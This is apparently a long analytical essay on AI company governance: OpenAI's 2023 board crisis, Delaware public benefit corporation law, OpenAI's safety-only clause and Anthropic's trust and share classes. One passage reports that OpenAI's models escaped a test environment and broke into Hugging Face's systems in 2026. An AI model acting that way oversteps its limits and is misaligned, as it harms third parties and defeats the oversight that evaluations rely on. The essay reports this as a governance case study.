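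Accounts differ on how many people signed. Fried and Reiter give 700 of 770 employees, or 91%. Another figure, nearly 95%, would mean about 730 people, and Field's "more than 750" would mean over 97%. People probably kept signing after reporters made their first counts. The difference hardly matters for the argument, because a board that loses nine-tenths of its staff is in much the same position as one that loses nearly all of them.

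The two sides reached an agreement on Wednesday 22 November. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, two new directors joined him, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman also wanted a board seat but did not get one until March 2024. The nonprofit still controlled the company and had the same legal powers as before.

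### Could the company's destruction serve the mission?

Toner had a better legal argument than Kwon. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's purpose, which OpenAI's contracts put ahead of profit, so they had no obligation to keep the company going. Directors with such a duty could rightly let a company collapse if that were the only way to stop it from releasing something catastrophic. Sutskever testified that he could imagine such extreme circumstances, but that in November 2023 his own answer was "definitely" no.

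The employees' threat to leave meant the directors could not have what they wanted, an OpenAI without Altman but with its staff. If OpenAI had collapsed, the employees would have gone on building models under Altman at Microsoft, which answers to its shareholders and has no nonprofit above it. The alternative was an OpenAI that Altman ran under a nonprofit with new directors. Someone who cared only about the mission could reasonably prefer that alternative, so the board's surrender does not prove that it put money before the mission.

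A merger with Anthropic might have been another option. After the dismissal, Anthropic at first expressed "excitement" about the idea, according to Sutskever's testimony as reported by Drew, a journalist at The Information. The merger could have put Dario Amodei in charge of both companies. But it would not have stopped OpenAI's staff from following Altman to Microsoft, and it did not happen.

### Why the board gave way

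The staff had a great deal of money at risk, and anyone who hoped to sell shares had a strong reason to want Altman back. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and were considering whether to value OpenAI's equity at zero. A sale went ahead in February 2024, after Altman's return.

Having that motive does not prove that any particular person signed because of it. Sutskever said under oath that he had not been worried about losing his equity. He told the court in 2026 that his stake was worth about $7 billion and that he had once turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). A co-founder may not be typical of 700 employees, many of whom had never had a chance to sell their shares.

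Financial motives also explain the threat to leave better than they would explain actually leaving. Staff who moved to Microsoft would have left a company whose shares were then close to worthless, and would have depended on Microsoft to make up the loss. They would have done best if the board gave in and they stayed. Someone who signed for the money could therefore have been at least partly bluffing, and the directors could find out only by waiting to see who left.

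It is hard to tell how much of the staff's support for Altman came from loyalty and how much from money. Hundreds of employees posted hearts online to support his return, and many added "OpenAI is nothing without its people." But Murati, who signed first, had given him a written list of complaints about "constant panic" and shifting priorities in September 2022. At the trial she said that he told different people opposite things. She backed his return anyway because she feared that OpenAI could "completely blow up", according to Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’*. Others may have signed for the same reason, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many employees admired him.

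There is less evidence that colleagues pressed people to sign. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees and saying, "There's been an evil coup." This account is second-hand and describes lobbying, not coercion. The form of the letter probably put more pressure on employees, because once most of a team had signed, anyone who refused would stand out and might be working for Altman again within days. The last hundred signatures are therefore weaker evidence of conviction than the first hundred. A secret ballot might have produced a lower figure, but it would have had to be much lower to help the board.

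Microsoft gave the staff somewhere to go together. Murati testified that Google DeepMind and Musk's AI companies were also trying to recruit them, and she asked Nadella for a public statement so that OpenAI would not "lose researchers to Demis [Hassabis, of DeepMind] or Elon". According to Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*, a Romanian report that draws on Forbes, rallying staff around Microsoft and the software company Salesforce was a key part of her plan to keep OpenAI in one piece. Without Microsoft's offer, each researcher would have had to decide alone, and they might have scattered among several employers.

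Musk's lawyers made the stronger claim that Microsoft had helped to engineer a "coup". California Insider reported that they questioned Altman about his conditions for returning, which included the removal of the old board and a new one vetted with Nadella's approval. The text messages show Nadella taking part in the bargaining. Altman wrote that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo that one proposed arrangement "doesn't work". But Murati wrote most of the messages between her and Nadella, and they read more like executives looking for a powerful ally than like Microsoft carrying out its own plan.

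Finally, the directors never gave the staff a convincing reason for the dismissal. Toner blamed Murati for much of this. Toner testified that Murati wanted the board to "legitimize" the decision before she would serve as interim chief, but would not tell her own team that her complaints had helped to cause it. According to Field, Toner said that Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and did not understand that her own choice would decide the outcome. Murati said the directors' handling of the dismissal "caused complete and utter chaos". Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

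Both women have a point. The directors' best evidence came from Murati, who did not want to support it publicly, and they should have found that out before they acted. They could have asked her beforehand what she was prepared to tell the staff, and chosen another interim chief if she would not tell them anything. They could also have told Microsoft earlier. Instead, the board gave employees one vague paragraph, while Altman's side told them a great deal.

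The order of events suggests which pressures mattered most. Investors and executives lobbied the directors all weekend, but the directors appointed Shear anyway, so lobbying alone was not enough. Early on Monday Murati told Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that the board was close to resigning because Sutskever had signed the petition. The other three directors were still a majority and could have continued without him, but he was the board's only remaining link to the research staff and had written the memo against Altman. The petition, Microsoft's offer and Sutskever's defection all came within about a day, and no testimony so far shows whether the board would have survived any one of them alone.

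### The superstakeholder argument against the facts

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses the crisis to support a broader theory. Its title comes from an idea of the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who studied how public companies lose their social commitments. In their account, a bidder offers to buy a "clean" company and make it "dirty" but more profitable. Each small shareholder knows that one vote will not decide the outcome, so even those who prefer a clean company accept the offer. Directors who want to keep their jobs expect such a bid and make the company dirty themselves.

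OpenAI's investors could not sell the company to such a bidder, because the nonprofit controlled it. The Harvard chapter argues that drift happens anyway, through superstakeholders. It starts from the premise that OpenAI gave both its researchers and its computing supplier a share in future profits. The staff's share is well documented. Microsoft fits the premise less neatly, because it was an investor as well as a supplier, and the chapter says only that observers believe much of its investment took the form of computing credits. Either way, both the staff and Microsoft stood to gain from OpenAI's growth.

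The events of November 2023 only weakly support the chapter's inference that people with such stakes will prefer profit to the mission. In their letter, the staff accused the directors of having "undermined our mission and company". That may have been sincere, or it may have been the obvious thing to write to a board that cared about the mission. An employee who wanted a higher share price and one who thought Altman was the best person to build safe AI would both have signed. Distinguishing these motives would require a dispute in which the mission clearly conflicted with the share price and the staff knew it.

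The claim that these groups have more power than ordinary shareholders is much better supported. A shareholder who dislikes a decision can sell or sue, and the company carries on. OpenAI could not have remained a leading developer without 700 of its 770 employees. It also depended on Microsoft's servers, although the chapter reports no threat from Microsoft to switch them off. The fall in Microsoft's share price when the news broke gave it another reason to want a quick settlement. Microsoft got its way by offering jobs to OpenAI's staff, which was much easier to defend in public than cutting off a partner's computers.

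According to the chapter, OpenAI's documents were designed to keep out shareholders and left the board exposed to everyone else. This is largely right. The employees' written agreement to put the mission first did not stop them from signing the letter. But the documents still affected the terms of the settlement. The staff could not vote the directors out, so they needed the directors to resign and accept successors, which gave D'Angelo bargaining power. Without it, Altman probably would not have accepted a board that excluded him and kept one of the directors who had dismissed him.

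The chapter concludes that the company drifts toward profit, and some of what followed fits that conclusion. The new directors came mostly from senior positions in government and technology. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that she worried they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved her team and its Superalignment team, which had worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. Campbell left because she saw nowhere else in the company to do that work.

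But any drift began before the crisis. Campbell also said that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more focused on products over the years she worked there. Murati wrote in her 2022 complaint that the company's top goal was $100 million in revenue, and that Altman did not mind how it got there. At that time, the board was still in place and nobody had threatened to leave. Superstakeholders may have caused that change too, more slowly, through many small choices about what to work on, but Altman or the cost of computers may also have caused it. The crisis removed directors who might have slowed the change, which is a smaller effect than the theory requires.

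The chapter also suggests that the directors misjudged the staff because they were too far from the company's daily life. The testimony only partly supports this, because executives had told the directors directly that OpenAI would collapse without Altman. The directors may have thought the warning exaggerated, or believed it and decided to go ahead. The chapter says its writers "can only speculate" about what happened, and Fried and Reiter allow that the directors may simply have disliked Altman.

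### A threat nobody carried out

OpenAI's directors had as much legal control as private documents could give them, yet they could not make one dismissal last a week. That is enough to refute the claim that full legal control lets a board enforce its mission. It does not establish that staff will always win, because the case is known only because the board lost so publicly. If a board elsewhere quietly refused its staff something and kept them, it would not have made headlines.

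Only Brockman and a few others had left when the board gave in. Microsoft would have had to match hundreds of pay packages and find work for people whose models, code and data belonged to OpenAI. Some signatories would surely have changed their minds on seeing the contract. If half had stayed, Shear would have had a damaged but working company. The number who would have left is unknowable because the directors yielded to the threat before it was tested.

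It matters even more that the staff were fighting over who should run the company, not over whether to delay a model or finish a set of tests. In the worked example, staff own 25% of a company worth 100. If a safety delay reduces the company's value to 97, their holding falls from 25 to 24.25, so a threat to leave over the delay makes sense only if a rival offers something between those two figures. If a dismissal makes investors value the shares at zero, as some were considering in November 2023, the holding becomes worthless, and a threat to leave makes sense with almost any rival offer below 25.

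Delaying a release also doesn't remove a popular leader whom employees might follow out of the company, and some of the researchers would probably agree with the delay. So a board that postpones a release by three months has much less to fear from its staff than OpenAI's directors did. A board that orders the company to abandon its most profitable line of research would face a reaction closer to that of November 2023, because much of the value of employees' shares would again be at stake.

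## What a charter can require of directors

A board that postpones a release by three months may anger its investors. Whether they could win in court depends on what the company's charter requires of its directors. OpenAI's for-profit arm and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so the same statute applies to both, but their charters differ on safety.

### The three-way balance

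Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit. Section 362 requires directors to balance that benefit with the interests of stockholders and of the people the company affects, but it sets no weights. A board can therefore claim to have balanced them whether it gives up a little profit for the public or a great deal.

Section 365 protects directors who make that choice. They meet their duties to the company and its stockholders if their decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's shares does not normally count as a conflict of interest, so a director with $50 million in stock can vote for an early launch and keep this protection.

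The section also provides that directors owe no duty to anyone on the basis of that person's interest in the public benefit. Anthropic's stated benefit concerns humanity as a whole, but an interest in that benefit does not entitle anyone to sue its directors.

Even a successful suit might cost the directors nothing. Delaware companies can exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365, a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. A founder who wanted a firmer commitment could therefore write into the charter that neglecting the mission is a breach of loyalty.

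Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's account of its governance, describes the law fairly. It says public benefit corporation (PBC) status "expressly permits" directors to balance stockholders' financial interests with other interests and gives them "legal latitude".

### Who can sue

A shareholder in an ordinary Delaware corporation needs only a single share to bring a derivative suit, meaning a suit on the company's behalf, according to a casebook on the open platform H2O. In a PBC, Section 367 allows a suit over the balance only if the plaintiffs together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the plaintiffs need 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The $2 million threshold is the lower one for any company worth more than $100 million.

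In a private company worth $1 trillion, a 2% stake is worth about $20 billion. Only a few investors could meet that threshold alone, and most of them would have billions of dollars that depend on the company's growth. An exception is the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit, which held 26% of the for-profit company after the reorganisation of October 2025. But the foundation can remove directors, which is quicker than suing them.

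Listing the same company on an exchange would cut the threshold from $20 billion to $2 million, or 0.0002% of its shares. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported an expected value of $1.5 trillion. Once Anthropic lists, a charity or a small fund that cares about safety could afford a large enough stake to sue. It would have to buy the shares before the disputed decision, because Delaware generally requires the plaintiff in a derivative suit to have held stock at the time.

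The lower threshold also helps investors who think the board has sacrificed too much profit. Anyone who sues must still overcome section 365.

### What it takes to drop the purpose

A company can also drop its public benefit by amending its charter. Until 2020, Delaware required two-thirds of the voting shares to approve a company's conversion into a PBC or its return to ordinary status. Under the original act, some stockholders who objected to a conversion could also have a court set a price for their shares. The 2020 amendments removed these special rules. Today the board proposes the change and a majority of the outstanding voting shares must approve it, as with most charter amendments. This made it easier both to become a PBC, as the software company Veeva Systems did in 2021, and to return to ordinary status.

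A charter can impose stricter requirements than the statute. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI requires OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company formed in the reorganisation, to get the foundation's written approval before changing its mission. This requirement lasts as long as the foundation keeps its special class of shares. The foundation must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents.

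According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its share sale, a company organised by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. That would be enough to approve a new corporate purpose once the board had proposed it, unless the charter requires a larger majority.

Anthropic has changed the purpose clause in its certificate of incorporation before. The software developer Willison (2026) compared versions of the certificate and found that the 2021 version included the phrase "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", which later versions replaced with humanity's long-term benefit. The change looks harmless and may even have brought the clause closer to the founders' concerns about AI, but it shows that the people who can vote on a purpose clause can change it if they want to.

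### Two charters compared

The two companies' purposes are worded similarly, and neither contains the word "safety". The companies differ mainly in what their directors may consider when a decision involves safety.

| | OpenAI Group | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit | To ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity | The responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity |
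| What directors weigh in ordinary business | Profit, the people affected and the mission | Profit, the people affected and the mission |
| What directors weigh on safety and security | The mission only | Profit, the people affected and the mission |
| Strength of the commitment | A requirement on safety and security, otherwise close to permission | Close to permission |

OpenAI Group's safety-only clause is unusually strict. It requires directors to decide safety and security issues by the mission alone, without considering stockholders' financial interests or any other interest. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made the clause a condition of not opposing the reorganisation, so the company cannot quietly remove it.

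The statute requires Anthropic's directors, too, to balance competing interests. Almost any informed and honest decision satisfies that duty, so in practice it allows them to favour safety but rarely requires them to. The same is true of OpenAI Group's directors on matters other than safety and security.

A lot therefore depends on which decisions count as safety and security. Not For Private Gain, which had campaigned against the reorganisation, welcomed the clause in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) but regretted that it does not explicitly cover lobbying. The clause clearly covers the release of a dangerous model. It might also cover a contract with the military, or a training method that makes a model cheaper to run but harder to monitor. If the board treats the training method as an engineering question, directors will weigh profit when deciding whether to use it. Not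 For Private Gain (2026) noted in September that OpenAI had still not explained publicly how it interprets "safety and security".

The clause also binds directors, but employees make most of the decisions that affect safety. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation in late June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The models crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

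Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the safety-only clause, partly because of this incident. The events are good evidence of poor safety practice but weaker evidence of a breach. Proving a breach would require showing that directors made a decision about the tests and let money influence it. The public does not know whether the board's safety committee had heard about the earlier problems.

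### A disputed release

Suppose a company has finished a model that criminals might be able to use to shut down a power grid, causing $100 billion of damage. Three more months of testing would show whether they could, but the delay would cost the company $1 billion in profit and the public $500 million in benefits.

The company's seven directors have all read the same reports. Three put the chance of an attack at 0.1%, which makes the expected harm from releasing now $100 million. Another three put it at 2%, or $2 billion of expected harm. The seventh puts it at 1%, or $1 billion.

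Each of the first six directors would vote the same way under either charter. Those who expect $100 million of harm think the public benefit alone justifies a release, and those who expect $2 billion would delay even if profit counted in full. They disagree about how much harm to expect, and a purpose clause cannot settle that.

The seventh director has the deciding vote. Under a three-way balance, she can weigh the company's $1 billion profit and the public's $500 million benefit against $1 billion of expected harm, and vote to release. If she may consider only the mission, she can't count the company's profit, so the harm exceeds the benefit and she should vote to delay. In this example, the safety-only clause changes how a director should vote if she puts the risk between 0.5% and 1.5%.

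Directors don't usually make decisions with calculations like these, and the statute does not require them to. Under Anthropic's charter, the seventh director could also choose delay, because she is allowed to give the risk of a blackout more weight than the profit. A judge would probably uphold her vote either way, because she was informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a choice that a sensible person could have agreed with.

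OpenAI Group's charter gives her less freedom, but a judge would find it hard to tell whether she had followed it. If she wrote to a colleague that investors could not afford to lose $1 billion, that would be good evidence of a breach. If she said instead that she now put the risk at 0.4%, nobody could prove she didn't believe it. Section 365's special protection covers decisions that involve the balance, so it may not apply to a decision on safety alone. Even so, American courts generally defer to directors who inform themselves and act in good faith, and are not equipped to settle a dispute among AI testers.

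Directors can also defend seeking profit as a means to the mission. A director might argue that the company needs the $1 billion to pay for safety research, or that a delay would let a less careful rival take the market. Neither argument appeals to stockholders' interests, so the safety-only clause would seem to allow both. The arguments may be right, but a director who cared only about the share price would probably make them too.

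The clause would still matter to directors who take it seriously. Lawyers would advise the board to leave investors' losses out of its discussion, and a director who wanted to delay a release would not have to justify the cost. The clause would matter most in clear cases. If all the testers agreed that the risk was grave and the board released the model anyway, a court would have much less reason to defer to the board's judgment.

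### What the legal shield is worth

The first argument for PBC status is that it gives directors who want to do the right thing more legal room to do it. Stavros Gadinis, the legal scholar sceptical of what legal form can guarantee, gave an example in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. When Elon Musk offered to buy Twitter, his price was far above what the directors' advisers thought the company was worth. Gadinis said that refusing would have breached the directors' duties to stockholders, even if they had considered Musk the wrong person to run a public forum. The directors of a PBC could have taken the public's interest into account.

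An AI developer could face a similar bid from a buyer who planned to cut its safety testing. In an ordinary corporation, the directors might have to accept the highest price once they decided to sell. PBC directors could turn the buyer down and explain why. Fried and Reiter likewise find that fiduciary duties do not stop the directors of OpenAI or Anthropic from putting other objectives, including the mission, ahead of profit.

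Investors in a PBC also have fair warning. Anthropic says in its filing that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public benefit, even at the expense of near-term shareholder value, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Someone who bought shares after that disclosure would have a weak complaint if the company delayed a launch by three months.

Sceptics can reply that directors rarely need this legal protection. Courts already give the board of any corporation wide discretion over everyday business, and a board that delays a product can nearly always say that a safer product will earn more in the long run. The protection is most useful in two uncommon situations, when the company is being sold or when directors openly admit that a decision will never pay for itself.

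A more serious weakness is that legal protection does not make directors use it. When OpenAI was planning its reorganisation, Not for Private Gain objected that a PBC's directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless the charter added one. The safety-only clause later partly met that objection. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told La Nación that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic was already downplaying its willingness to pay for safety. A prospectus is a poor guide to that willingness, since lawyers write it to protect the company from claims by investors, but this one gives sceptics no reason to change their minds.

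Reporting rules put little pressure on an unwilling board. Section 366 requires a PBC to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring them, and need not publish the report unless the charter or bylaws require it. A charter can also require the board to use an outside standard or get outside certification. OpenAI Group has agreed with the attorneys general to publish a report every year, but no outsider has to certify it.

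There is little experience to settle the argument. La Nación calls the use of this legal form by companies potentially worth trillions of dollars "uncharted territory". The PBCs that already trade on exchanges, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller, and a mistake at one of them would do far less harm. Until courts have dealt with a dispute of this size, the best guide is the wording of the statute, which favours directors whichever way they decide.

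### The promise to stop competing

The OpenAI Charter commits the company to more than either certificate does. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI and to start assisting it, which could mean giving up most of the company's commercial value. OpenAI's leaders made this promise in 2018 because they feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

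The promise had some legal force under the operating agreement of OpenAI's old for-profit company, which OpenAI Group replaced in 2025. OpenAI Group's agreement with California requires it to publish the OpenAI Charter and describes the Charter as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called this "one of the key concessions". But Not For Private Gain points out that the promise would legally bind OpenAI Group only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't.

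The promise may still have some indirect force. If OpenAI took the Charter off its website, it would break its agreement with California. A lawyer could also argue that racing a careful rival to AGI is a safety issue, so directors must consider only the mission when deciding whether to keep racing. The lawyer could cite Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who once said of the mission that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it", according to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. The argument is plausible, but a board that wanted to keep competing could answer that humanity is better off with OpenAI in the lead.

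OpenAI has not had to act on its promise to help, because it decides whether the conditions apply. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, but OpenAI would first have to accept that Anthropic shared its values, took safety seriously and was close to building AGI first. The Charter's two-year trigger is also open to dispute, because experts disagree about how soon anyone will build AGI and what would count as AGI.

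OpenAI's leaders have little reason to concede any of this. In 2026, Sam Altman said he expected the company to have an internal system by the end of the year that he would call AGI. If he believes that, he has no reason to think a rival will reach AGI first. If OpenAI did fall behind, it could say AGI was still many years away, and the Charter gives no outsider the power to overrule it. In September 2026 the promise remained on OpenAI's website, but Not For Private Gain was still asking the company to confirm it and explain how it would work.

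If OpenAI's directors decided to keep the promise, the value of the staff's shares would collapse, and employees would have a strong reason to leave. This might not defeat the directors' purpose, because researchers who moved to the project that OpenAI had agreed to assist would be helping it directly. The promise would fail if they went instead to a third company that was less careful than OpenAI or that project.

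## Boards and trusts set up to protect the mission

A purpose clause sets out what directors should weigh, but whoever appoints the directors chooses who makes that judgment. In the example of the disputed release, the seventh director's vote decided the outcome. Investors who could fill that seat would look for someone concerned about losing $1 billion, while guardians could look for someone more concerned about the blackout, and either choice would comply with the charter.

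Guardians who can remove a director also don't need to prove to a judge what influenced her vote. They can replace her because they no longer trust her, and they can do it before the release.

Nobody supervises the directors and trustees who guard the mission. Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals". A company can tie its chief executive's pay to profits, but nobody can measure the benefit to humanity well enough to tie a trustee's bonus to it. Guardians who neglect the mission or pursue a foolish version of it may keep their seats.

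### Ben & Jerry's

The oldest of the three known cases began in 2000, when the consumer-goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's. Under the deal, independent directors who chose their own successors controlled the Ben & Jerry's board. They could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission, while Unilever controlled operations and finance. For about two decades, the two sides settled their disagreements in private.

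In July 2021 the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, pushed through an announcement, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the firm that sold its ice cream in Israel. Opponents of the decision boycotted both companies, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and an activist investor stepped in. Lawsuits followed in the United States and Israel. Unilever's chief executive resigned during the dispute, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth.

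The directors did not get what they wanted either, because in 2022, before the licence ran out, Unilever gave the Israeli firm everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", meaning that guardians harm investors and also bring about the opposite of their own aim. Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in 2025, and the new parent later imposed the term limit on the independent directors. Ben & Jerry's has also accused Unilever of dismissing the brand's chief executive, David Stever, for supporting the brand's political activism, according to Fortune (2026).

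The case is good evidence that guardians can cost investors a lot of money, though Unilever's value moves by billions for many reasons and the dispute may explain only part of the fall. It is weaker evidence that guardians defeat their own missions. Mittal's board failed because Unilever had kept enough power to work around it. The directors could announce a decision about Israel, but they did not control the business arrangements needed to carry it out. If they had, investors would have lost at least as much, but the sales would have stopped, as the guardians intended.

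Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. This is relevant to weighing the paper's argument but is not a reason to dismiss it.

### Too little or too much

Critics usually argue that guardians do too little. They argue that guardians will give way when the mission becomes expensive, because they need investors' money, partners' computers and the goodwill of founders and staff who hold shares. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen, but add the opposite worry, that guardians may do too much because no one can stop them.

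OpenAI is their other example. They argue that the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 nearly wiped out the investors and ended up with less influence over safety than before. They conclude from these two cases that guardians can be "worse than useless".

But OpenAI's directors lost within five days, which suggests that they did not have too much power. Both boards announced something they could not carry through, because Ben & Jerry's directors needed Unilever's cooperation and OpenAI's needed the staff's. If they had judged their own strength better, they might have asked for less and got it. More power might have got them everything they asked for, which would have been good or bad depending on whether they were right. Two companies are too few to estimate how often such boards would be right.

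Fried and Reiter do not claim that guardians always fail, and they point out that the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's worked well enough for twenty years. But they predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors cannot dismiss. OpenAI did not exactly choose its guardians, who are a legacy of its start as a nonprofit.

The argument about competition is harder to answer. If guardians make one company give up a profitable but dangerous project, rivals without guardians will rush to take it over, so guardians at one or two companies do society little good. This is about right if a rival can release an equally capable model the following week, but too strong if the cautious company leads by many months, because its delay then gives everyone else time to prepare.

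### Why Hershey and Novo Nordisk are poor comparisons

Foundations and trusts have controlled some very large companies for decades without a crisis of this kind. The Hershey Trust controls the chocolate maker and the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the Danish drug company, though both companies have outside investors. A founder might reasonably cite them as proof that a company can keep a mission while listed on the stock market.

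Fried and Reiter reject the comparison because those missions align with investors' interests. The Hershey Trust supports a school for children from poor families, and Hershey's dividends help pay for it. A trustee who cared only about the children would still want Hershey to sell more chocolate. The Novo Nordisk Foundation gives grants for medical research, and can give more when the company sells more medicine. The people charged with protecting an AI developer's mission, by contrast, may have to tell the company not to sell its best product.

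Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, which also answer to mission-driven owners, lack the conflict for a different reason: they have no profit-seeking investors for those owners to overrule.

People buy shares in Hershey and Novo Nordisk even though they cannot control either company, but that doesn't mean they would keep buying if the controlling trust regularly gave up their profits.

### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

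The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them. The foundation's own directors choose their successors, as the nonprofit's directors did in 2023, so Fried and Reiter describe them as "fully insulated" from investors.

The foundation's power over the company's board is a weaker safeguard when the same people sit on both boards. At the reorganisation of October 2025, Altman and all but one of the foundation's other directors also sat on the company's board. If that board had neglected safety, these directors would have had to find themselves at fault and vote to remove themselves. The restructuring agreements with the attorneys general gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors who do not serve on the company's board. Two directors can question decisions and have their objections recorded in the minutes, but they can't outvote the rest.

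One advantage of the overlap is that someone who sits on the company's board hears about a planned launch when managers propose it, while a separate foundation board might learn of it from the newspapers. The directors in 2023 complained that they could not rely on the chief executive to tell them what the company was doing.

The exception in 2025 was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and attends the company's board meetings as an observer. The SSC can require OpenAI to take safety measures and can halt the release of a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. This is the most direct power any guardian at either company holds, because the committee can use it without first replacing a director or winning a vote of the company's board.

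Kolter has testified that the committee twice formally requested delays of models. That is some of the best evidence that guardians at an AI developer act between crises, and it counts against the view that they always do too little. The committee made both requests without setting off a revolt like the one of November 2023, which fits the earlier argument that a board can order a short delay at little risk. But a request is milder than an order. Managers may accept a request for two more weeks of tests but fight hard against an order to shelve a product for a year, so the two requests are a poor guide to how they would respond to such an order.

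Critics also doubt that the SSC has enough staff. Its members are part-time directors with other jobs. They cannot test a leading model themselves, so they depend on reports from OpenAI's employees, most of whom own shares. If a summary showed that a model passed 19 of 20 safety tests, a committee without its own experts might never think to ask whether the testers had dropped a twenty-first. To check, it would also have to be free to look at the raw results. The committee might also hear too late about dangers that arise before a release, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

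The foundation also has a financial interest in the company, because the value of its 26% stake determines how much it can give away. If the company is worth $1 trillion, a safety decision that lowers its value by 1% costs the foundation $2.6 billion. Its directors could sincerely believe that $2.6 billion in grants would do more for humanity than another month of testing. In this respect the foundation is more like the Hershey Trust than Fried and Reiter's contrast suggests, which makes it a less reliable guardian of the mission.

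Neither investors nor employees can vote to undo this design. The foundation's directors could agree to weaken it, but the attorneys general would have a say. The other way to change it is to make the directors resign, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 with no legal power to remove them.

### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic's shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026. The company sold them at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for retail investors.

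These investors bought a claim on profits but very little control. Anthropic has five classes of stock, and the two with the most power over the company carry no claim on its profits.

| Class | Who holds it | What its holders vote on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Almost nothing | Yes |
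| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of the Class T directors | No |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders organised | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) holds a single Class T share, which lets its trustees choose the Class T directors, a majority of the seven-member board. The trust is supposed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who elect new trustees themselves. They do not run the company, and NDTV Profit notes that they cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. They would have to appoint directors willing to do so.

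The founders hold the single Class F share through Founder LLC. The share's voting weight adjusts whenever Anthropic issues stock, so it always carries 50.1% of the general vote. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that each founder has one vote on how to use the share, and that a majority usually decides. If they cannot agree, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A holders. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that four people can therefore control a majority of the general vote. That majority elects every director the trust does not.

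Anthropic wrote in its filing that the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the company also warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions against their financial interests, even in the long term.

### The seventh seat

The trust elects four of the seven directors, as most accounts say, but it needs a board committee's consent to fill one of those seats. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three directors directly and that the other shareholders, led by the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but it can neither appoint nor remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

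Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations. It exempts companies in which one holder controls the election of directors, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. According to *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Standard, Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the nominating committee. The trust's power over the board therefore legally allows a founder to sit on a committee where she can help limit that power.

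If a vote at Anthropic split the trust's three directors from the founders' three, a seventh director acceptable to both sides would cast the deciding vote. That may be a sensible way to choose her, but it makes the trust's majority less firm than "four of seven" suggests, and the trust could not replace her if she favoured every launch.

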